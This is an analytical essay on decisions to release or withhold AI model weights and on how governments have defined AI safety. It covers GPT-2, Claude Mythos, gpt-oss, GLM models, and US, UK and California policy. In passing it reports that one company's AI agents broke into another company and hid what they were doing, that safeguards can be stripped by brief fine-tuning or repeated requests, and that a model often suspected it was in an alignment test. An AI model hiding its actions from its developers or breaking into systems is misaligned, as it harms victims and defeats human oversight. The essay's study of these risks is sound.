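A company can resume research it has paused, as OpenAI did in October 2026, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has to decide beforehand whether publishing is safe. Developers have reached opposite conclusions, and OpenAI and Meta have each reached both.

Developers' stated reasons for releasing or withholding model weights need careful reading, because the choice a developer calls safe is often the one that suits its business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and would have a motive to keep the weights private even if nobody could misuse them. Meta made its money from advertising in 2024 and lost little by giving its models away. These choices therefore don't help settle whether professed principles affect conduct, as Skinner argued and Namier denied. There is better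 evidence that they do when a developer withholds a model from customers who would pay for it.

| Date | Model and developer | Decision | Safety reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | Publish a small version and hold back the full one, for nine months as it turned out | People could mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, Meta | Publish the weights | Outsiders can inspect an open model, and a few companies don't hold all the power |
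| August 2025 | gpt-oss, OpenAI | Publish the weights | Even a version retrained to do harm added little to existing dangers |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Offer the model only to chosen organisations | It was too good at hacking |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Delay the weights and give security firms early access | It could help attackers |

### OpenAI's early reasons for closing

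On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders about a blog essay that questioned whether AI research should be open. The essay was concerned with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system very quickly improves far beyond human ability. Sutskever accepted that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become "less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant everyone should share the benefits and that it was fine not to share the science, and Elon Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

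OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, when Musk was suing it partly for abandoning openness. The quotation in its post leaves out Sutskever's next remark, which VentureBeat quoted from the full email, that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being "for recruitment purposes". So at least one founder already saw openness as a way to attract researchers and expected safety to require secrecy later, while the company's public announcement emphasised wide distribution.

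Three years later, in February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. It feared ordinary misuse, such as misleading news, online impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI and outside researchers could look for misuse and study what the next size might add.

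OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. Researchers at Cornell had asked readers to rate the credibility of news stories written by the model, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised the full version's writing about 95% of the time, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

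Some critics had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the apparent lack of misuse seemed to support them. But OpenAI could observe only misuse that left public traces, and spammers in 2019 had cheaper methods. The delay also had less effect than it appeared to, because in August two recent Brown University graduates built and published their own copy of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

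### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In the model's system card, which describes its tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". It instead offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. When it later widened the programme, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

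Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's claims. It separated two skills an attacker needs, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both. The first is discovering a flaw in a program, such as a line of code that lets someone corrupt the computer's memory. The second is exploiting that flaw by working out which input will corrupt the memory in a way that helps the attacker.

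Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had pointed to comparisons in which the two models scored about the same, but several of these used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

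The evidence on discovery was weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the programme, and earlier models given that much computing might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantage in discovery was probably that it wasted less of people's time, because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

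This supports Anthropic's reason for closing the model better than its account of what defenders would gain, since the model improved most clearly at turning flaws into break-ins, the skill attackers need. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who objected that Anthropic advertised a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did test it, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up over previous frontier models". Most researchers still had to rely on Anthropic, its partners and a government agency for assessments of the model, which is a real drawback of closing a model on safety grounds.

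Anthropic gave up sales, which supports Skinner's argument, though it also gained a great deal of attention. It intended the restriction to be temporary. In a statement quoted by Willison, who thought the trade-off reasonable, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. Baptista and Chen describe the current Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic could sell one version and restrict the other because it had kept the weights.

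### Inspection and repair

In October 2023, as the British government prepared to host its AI safety summit, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Columbia University coordinated an open letter on safety and openness. Its more than 1,800 signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of private ones and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They wrote that "openness is an antidote not a poison". This was redescription in Skinner's sense, since they presented something that looked reckless as safe.

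*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia held in November 2024, makes a more detailed case. It reports that openness can improve safety by letting outsiders examine models, build their own protections and adapt them to their own languages and cultures. For example, a researcher with the weights can study which internal features lead to a particular answer. Even partial access can help, because some safety measurements require the probabilities a model assigned to its possible answers, which companies often don't provide through their paid services.

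François and colleagues also argue that safety is a property of a whole system at least as much as of a model. If a model writes a convincing phishing email, whether anyone is harmed depends on the spam filter, the recipient's bank and many other things that the model's developer doesn't control. This is a good reason to build defences outside the model, but not a reason for developers to ignore what the model makes possible, since a filter designed for clumsy phishing may fail against thousands of carefully personalised messages.

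The meeting's participants admitted serious gaps. They had few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, and few defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Most closed services come with some built-in filters, while a business that downloads an open model has to assemble its own. These admissions are more credible because they went against the interest of participants from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depended on open models.

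Published weights also provide less transparency than the word "open" suggests. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 prominent language models from 2019 to 2023. Developers had published the weights about as often as they had kept them private, but had usually withheld the training data and the code and data for their safety tests. An outsider could run and probe such a model but could not check how its developer had decided it was safe. Eiras and colleagues favour responsible open release, though they limit their case to the near and middle term, before any breakthrough that makes AI dramatically more capable.

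### Why nobody can recall or fully safeguard an open model

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can remove most of that behaviour by training the model a little more on examples of compliance. A closed service has further protections, including programs that screen requests and staff who ban abusive customers, but the developer runs these itself and they don't come with the weights.

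AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that safeguards were barely an obstacle to hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one, but it complied without any retraining when the testers repeated the request a few times.

AISI regards open release of a dangerous model as a "persistent and irreversible" risk, because copies can spread to private machines that nobody monitors. But it also lists a benefit of private copies, which is that a hospital or research group that downloads a model has a stable system that its developer can't change, withdraw or use to collect patients' data. A developer able to recall a model from criminals could also take it away from everyone else. So the two sides can agree about these facts and disagree only about how much control anyone should keep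 after a release.

### Meta and the balance of power

Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the best-known argument for open weights in a July 2024 letter accompanying Llama 3.1, whose largest version was then among the most capable open models. He wrote that open source would stop a few companies from holding all the power and let people deploy AI "more evenly and safely across society" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

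Zuckerberg divided the dangers into unintentional and intentional harm. He thought open models were safer against unintentional harm because many people could examine them. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he said that unintentional harm covers most of what people fear about AI. He thought large institutions would keep individuals who intended harm in check by running the same models with far more computing power.

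He made a different argument about hostile states. Closing American models would not keep them from China, he wrote, because a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies can't stop a skilled spy. The blogger Hasnain, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, quotes this passage and reacts first with "yikes" and then with "this makes sense". A month earlier, Aschenbrenner had cited the same weak security as a reason for a lockdown. The disagreement is about whether tighter security would work and what its drawbacks would be.

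Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models, and that it wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's closed system. These are good commercial reasons to publish weights, but they would no longer apply if Meta began to sell its models or had one good enough to sell.

Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to open a model if AI's capabilities changed significantly, according to Fortune. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private, though Zuckerberg promised new open models in the same family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

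Four months later Zuckerberg returned to the case for openness in an essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He thinks looking for one perfectly aligned superintelligence is a mistake, because people's values conflict and no single system could be good to all of them. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the systems would find and repair one another's weaknesses.

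Zuckerberg's argument works better for lawyers than for hackers. In a trial, both sides get a turn before a judge, but a hacker can choose when to attack and needs to find only one weakness. Defenders have to repair every important system in time, including old machines that nobody maintains. Zuckerberg recognises this problem in the short run, and proposes that companies help governments protect critical systems and give them early versions of new models. His argument is weaker still for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. He replies that such attacks have historically been rare and that defenders have more resources.

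Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television series, superweapons that both sides keep when the ruling family splits. The writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks Zuckerberg misunderstands powerful AI. The dragons show that peace isn't guaranteed when both sides have the same weapon, though a series about a civil war can't show how likely peace is.

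Zuckerberg offers some evidence that defenders benefit from access to open models. He writes that Hugging Face used widely available ones in its response after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that Anthropic's restriction kept Mythos from most defenders just as open models were giving attackers something nearly as good. On this view, the worst arrangement is for careful developers to close their best models while others publish slightly weaker ones. Anthropic's partners did get a head start, but small firms without an invitation did not.

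Meta's practice has become a compromise. Along with the essay, it published Muse Glimmer, a set of models small enough to run on a laptop, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and let its independent board approve safety criteria for releases. When Meta released version 1.3, it had not decided whether to publish that model's weights, The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. Publishing small or older models while keeping the newest one private is close to what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

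Campaigners for a pause reject both opening and closing the weights as solutions. In their view, if a system is too dangerous for anyone to control, neither spreading it more evenly nor keeping it inside one company helps. In Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responded to Zuckerberg's essay by asking governments to help bring about a pause on advanced AI.

### Marginal risk and gpt-oss

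Much of the dispute about weights is really about what to compare a release with. A model that explains how to pick a lock does little harm if the same instructions are in every library. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to estimate how much risk open models add. An analyst first names a specific threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk open models add, estimates how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some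 of these steps, so the evidence was not enough to determine how much risk open models added.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison in August 2025 to justify releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In January, soon after DeepSeek published a strong open model, Altman had said that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about releasing open models. In July he postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, noting that the company couldn't take the weights back once it released them.

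In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acted as attackers, training gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises that required breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text.

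The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it was not a substantial advance on them. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

This was a much better test than checking whether the original model refused harmful requests, because the researchers assumed that someone would remove the safeguards. But they estimated only what their own team could do with the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available to people with better methods. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish, because it faced competition from Chinese open models, so the decision doesn't show what it would have done if the results had been slightly worse.

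Every argument from marginal risk has a second limit, which is that small increases add up. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers carry out 100 serious break-ins a year with existing tools, and each new open model adds 4. Five developers can each publish a model and truthfully call the increase small, but together they have added 20. Each release also raises the baseline against which people judge the next one. And if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, a developer can argue that its own release adds only a few weeks of harm. This argument adapts the first premise of the racing argument, that someone will publish the model anyway, to conclude that a careful company may as well do so.

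### Applying the test to GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and AISI tested its hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. In 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

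Attackers could already pay for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic can monitor its customers and ban them, and nobody can do that to someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home. A better baseline for judging what GLM-5.2 added is what attackers could do with a closed model before its developer stopped them. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at about $46 for a long run against the simulated network, compared with $85 for either of the Claude models.

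So the marginal risk of GLM-5.2 came mainly from would-be attackers whom a closed service would have blocked. Saxe thinks this group is large and that GLM-5.2 removed their last serious obstacle. He expects a black market in access to such models. He may be right, but nobody has counted them, and AISI's simulated networks had no defenders fighting back.

It also helps estimate the benefit of Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. If an open model will match a closed one after six months, keeping the closed one private gives defenders at most six months to repair their systems before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. AISI calls this a period of preparation. The restriction achieves little if defenders waste that time or never learn which repairs they need.

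Z.ai, a company known for publishing its models, soon made the argument for closing weights itself. In August it delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The company had adopted a form of Anthropic's approach, at least for a while.

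How close GLM-5.3 came to the frontier depended on the test. Baptista and Chen report that by Z.ai's figures it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. The ExploitBench results are more informative, because Epoch AI had already concluded that the best models had nearly saturated CyberGym. A few weeks earlier, British and American government testers had given 41 ExploitBench tasks to Kimi K3, another Chinese open model. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of the attempts.

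### The American government and Chinese open models

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, gave President Biden a report on open weights that he had requested in an executive order. Using marginal risk as its standard, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to collect evidence, keep testing models and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, went further than the NTIA by encouraging American companies to publish open models.

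The government has kept the NTIA's idea of monitoring but now pays more attention to where a model comes from. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses leading Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open one at its release, about six months behind OpenAI's models overall. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

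That month Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, made the safety case for this policy. Hedlin accepts that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that developers can't recall a model once it is released, but argues that if the United States banned open models, people around the world would use Chinese ones instead. In Hedlin's view, American researchers are better placed to remove dangerous knowledge during training and to invent safeguards that users can't easily undo, because they have more computing power. Hedlin also argues that the two countries would find it easier to agree on safety rules if both had open models to regulate. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety.

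The proposal depends heavily on safeguards that survive retraining. AISI says that several methods could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but that none guarantees safety. If these methods work, an American model could be safer than the Chinese ones, but the Chinese models would still be available, and a criminal could download whichever was easier to misuse.

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They had studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They think a model could be harder to remove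 than the equipment was, because companies can adapt and rename it until nobody knows where it came from.

The chairmen describe several dangers as one security risk. American companies may come to depend on Chinese developers, who could change their licences or raise their prices. A Chinese model may also behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, which weakens the argument that outsiders can make open models safe by inspecting them. And attackers can use the models. The chairmen report that an American frontier company found Z.ai's newest open model about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous to release. They don't name the company, which may well compete with Z.ai, but they add that American government testers found Z.ai's model to be the most capable open model yet at hacking.

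Their recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also want an American open-weight programme, since businesses would otherwise have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) presents this choice as one of the questions behind the investigation. Zuckerberg also wants an American open-weight programme, but he wrote in his August essay that restricting foreign open models would not be an effective solution, according to Fortune (2026).

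The two recommendations are consistent if the danger comes from who made the model. An American model could free a company such as Airbnb from dependence on a Chinese supplier, and American officials could more easily question its developer. But it would do much less to stop attackers. The chairmen warn that anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and unless researchers find safeguards that last, the same will be true of the American models the chairmen want built.

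## Government documents: what states have meant by safety

The two House chairmen called Chinese models a security risk, but in 2023 governments had listed some of the same dangers, including hacking, under safety. A government's choice between the two words can matter more than a company's, because officials can write a definition into a law or an agency's duties. Government documents are easiest to compare by which harm they name, who has to prevent it, and what they have to do.

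### Three meanings of safety in four days

In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Delegates from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and from the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They called bias, privacy and fairness critically important but used the phrase "particular safety risks" only for the most capable models. They feared that people would deliberately misuse these models, or that developers would lose control of one that did not follow human intent.

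The delegates gave the companies building these models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and expected them to meet it by testing. Governments made a weaker promise, to study the risks together and write national policies that "may differ based on national circumstances". No government promised to limit training, and the declaration recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Countries with opposite plans could therefore all sign, as we would expect from Mooney and Hunt's idea of a consensus frame.

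On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. A White House official had told reporters that one of the speech's goals was "Defining AI Safety", according to a press note kept by The American Presidency Project (2023). Harris agreed that AI-made bioweapons could threaten humanity's existence, but asked whether it was not also existential for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because facial recognition misidentified him. She defined AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", so that AI would be "truly safe" (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

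In Stevenson's account of persuasive definition, a word like "truly" is a warning sign, and Harris was openly proposing a definition. But she also gave a reason for it by saying that these harms were already happening. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads her as asking "safety for whom?" and calls AI safety a boundary object, meaning something that different communities can work on together without agreeing what it is. A model could meet a standard written to prevent mass casualties and still discriminate against job applicants, and a fair model could still help someone build a weapon.

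President Biden had signed an order on AI two days before the speech, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It set out eight principles. Only the first, that AI must be "safe and secure", is mainly about testing models and about dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers each have a separate principle. Wang thinks safety in this order appears to cover everything from civil rights to biosecurity, which fits the order's overall scope better than its wording. Harris put wrongful imprisonment under safety, while the order she was promoting put it under civil rights. The difference had little practical effect as long as the government was pursuing both.

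The order's strictest requirement for frontier companies was to report information. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of tests in which staff attacked the model to find its faults. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. The rules did not require a company to stop if its test results were bad. Biden's safety order also included an argument for racing. He wrote that the speed of AI's progress compelled the United States to lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society".

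### A government that dropped the word

*Executive Order 14148* (Trump administration, 2025) revoked Biden's order, along with many of his other policies, on January 20, 2025, Donald Trump's first day back in office. It opens with a complaint about "radical practices" and diversity programmes. In March the White House formally notified Congress of the revocation in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

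Trump's replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), is barely a page and a half long, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of the Biden order he had revoked. It makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It identifies two problems, ideological bias in AI systems and government policies that hold back innovation. Trump told three of his advisers to lead the writing of an action plan and to work with the agencies to find and undo whatever in Biden's programme hindered this goal.

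Vice President JD Vance explained the change in Paris that February, at a successor to the Bletchley summit. He opened by saying he was not there to talk about AI safety, according to the R Street Institute's approving account, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

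This is close to what Stevenson called quasi-definition, since Vance left the meaning of "safety" alone but associated the word with timidity. He still warned of harms. *Four Pillars Roundup* (Boston Global Forum, 2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". According to Stancy's *'Deregulatory flavor'* (2025), he also warned against ideological bias and against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries".

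Vance could have made a safety argument for all this. If heavy rules delay a medical discovery, patients die waiting for it, and Habli's definition of acceptable risk allows that comparison. He talked about "opportunity" instead. If AI safety were a basic concept in Koselleck's sense, the new administration would have had to claim the word for its own position, but it set the word aside and people still listened. It could not dismiss safety entirely, however. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes his assurance that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window".

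### California's two bills

By Governor Gavin Newsom's count, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so its laws reach much of the industry. Its legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill addressed "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

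Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely and a written safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these rules.

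Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, partly on safety grounds. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so a large system doing something trivial would face stricter rules than a small one making medical decisions. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

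The objection about size is unlikely to have been decisive, though it is reasonable, since computing power is a crude measure of danger. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duties themselves changed more. Under the new law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but chooses the plan's capability thresholds itself. SB 53 does not ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk, or require a shutdown capability or an audit.

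As the bill went through, legislators also replaced the term "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks" and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. Supporters could still point out that the law made it illegal for a developer to make a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the law the first by a state to be aimed specifically at frontier AI.

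The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the narrowing from SB 1047 to SB 53 matters. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The attack did only slight damage, so it fits none of these three. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hid what they were doing, so the attack might qualify, but a company's lawyers could dispute that. SB 1047's wider definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt.

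Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own plans and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

| Text | Harm named | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control at the frontier; bias and privacy as separate concerns | Developers above all, with governments | Test models, share research, write national policies |
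| Harris's speech, November 2023 | Everything from extinction to a cancelled healthcare plan | Governments, companies and civil society | Set standards, pass laws, keep voluntary commitments |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Weapons, hacking and loss of control under "safe and secure"; discrimination and job losses under other headings | Federal agencies, led on safety by the Commerce Department | Write guidelines and collect companies' test results |
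| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties or damage of $500 million | Developers, auditors and a new state board | Take reasonable care, and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Ideological bias and barriers to innovation | Presidential advisers and federal agencies | Remove the barriers and plan for dominance |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Excessive regulation, bias and hostile states | The US government and its partners | Build, and regulate lightly |
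| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion | Developers, reporting to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Publish a plan, follow it and report incidents |

The Sanders-Casar bill would temporarily halt the training of more capable models across the industry, but none of these texts would. SB 1047 went furthest, because it could have required a developer to keep a finished model off the market.

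### What the institutes' new names changed

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and each took "safety" out of the name in 2025. Comparing each institute's work before and after the renaming gives a rough test of whether the word affected it. According to UK parliamentary records, a minister described the British institute's original purpose as giving the public sector the ability to test AI and research its safety. Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the American institute would write rigorous standards for testing whether models were safe for public use.

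| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| New in the mandate | An explicit focus on national security and crime | Assessing foreign models, and defending American companies against foreign regulation |
| Dropped | Work on bias and freedom of speech | "Safety" as the stated purpose |
| Leadership | Ian Hogarth remained chair | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had left four months earlier |
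| Published work since | Tests of models' hacking ability and studies of how they behave under test | Assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 |
| Unchanged | Testing the most capable models | Testing for risks to national security |

Britain offers the better test, because the same government was in office before and after its institute was renamed. In Washington a new administration had also arrived, so any changes at the institute might have happened even under the old name. When the British government announced the renaming, Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start, and the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. They had an obvious reason to present the change as smooth, but the institute's later publications largely support them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, has more to do with loss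 of control than with crime. It reported that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment test.

The American institute had also turned towards security before its name changed. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom described it as developing guidance on "national security risks". The British institute now has "security" in its name and the American one has neither "safety" nor "security", but both went on testing Chinese models for hacking ability, sometimes together.

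The evidence therefore suggests that the names reflected the work more than they shaped it, which is closer to Namier's view of professed principles than to Skinner's. Discrimination is the exception, because a researcher at an institute for AI safety could cite Harris's definition and ask to study the algorithm that took away a man's healthcare, while a researcher at the AI Security Institute would find that request much harder to make. People worried about unfair treatment lost grounds for asking a public body to study it, although those worried about losing control of AI kept most of what they had.

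### Why translation hides a difference

The British renaming might be hard to report in Chinese, because *anquan* means both safety and security, as *Sicherheit* does in German. Chinese speakers use it in their terms for food safety (*shipin anquan*), cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). If a translator used *anquan* for both of the institute's names, readers would see no change. Chinese writers can easily specify whether they mean an accident or an attack, but they can also use *anquan* without doing so.

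The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", so English readers see a choice between the two that the Chinese author may not have made. China's main official guide to AI risks has the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) lists it as coming from a national standards committee on cybersecurity. *Anquan* appears in both the guide's title, where translators write "safety", and the committee's name, where they write "security".

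The difference affects which harms people expect the word to include. China's 2023 rules for generative AI forbid output that incites people to overthrow the state or endangers national security. An official can describe such output, a leak of personal data and a model that resists shutdown all as problems of *anquan*. An American reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese document may think only of the last and overestimate how far the two governments agree. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that Chinese officials who write about *anquan* care only about political control. The 2025 edition of the framework warns that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", and Singhal thinks the framework goes further on this risk than European or Californian law.

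### Beijing and Washington respond to pacing

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for pacing AI development and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. Within days, Chinese officials described the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests.

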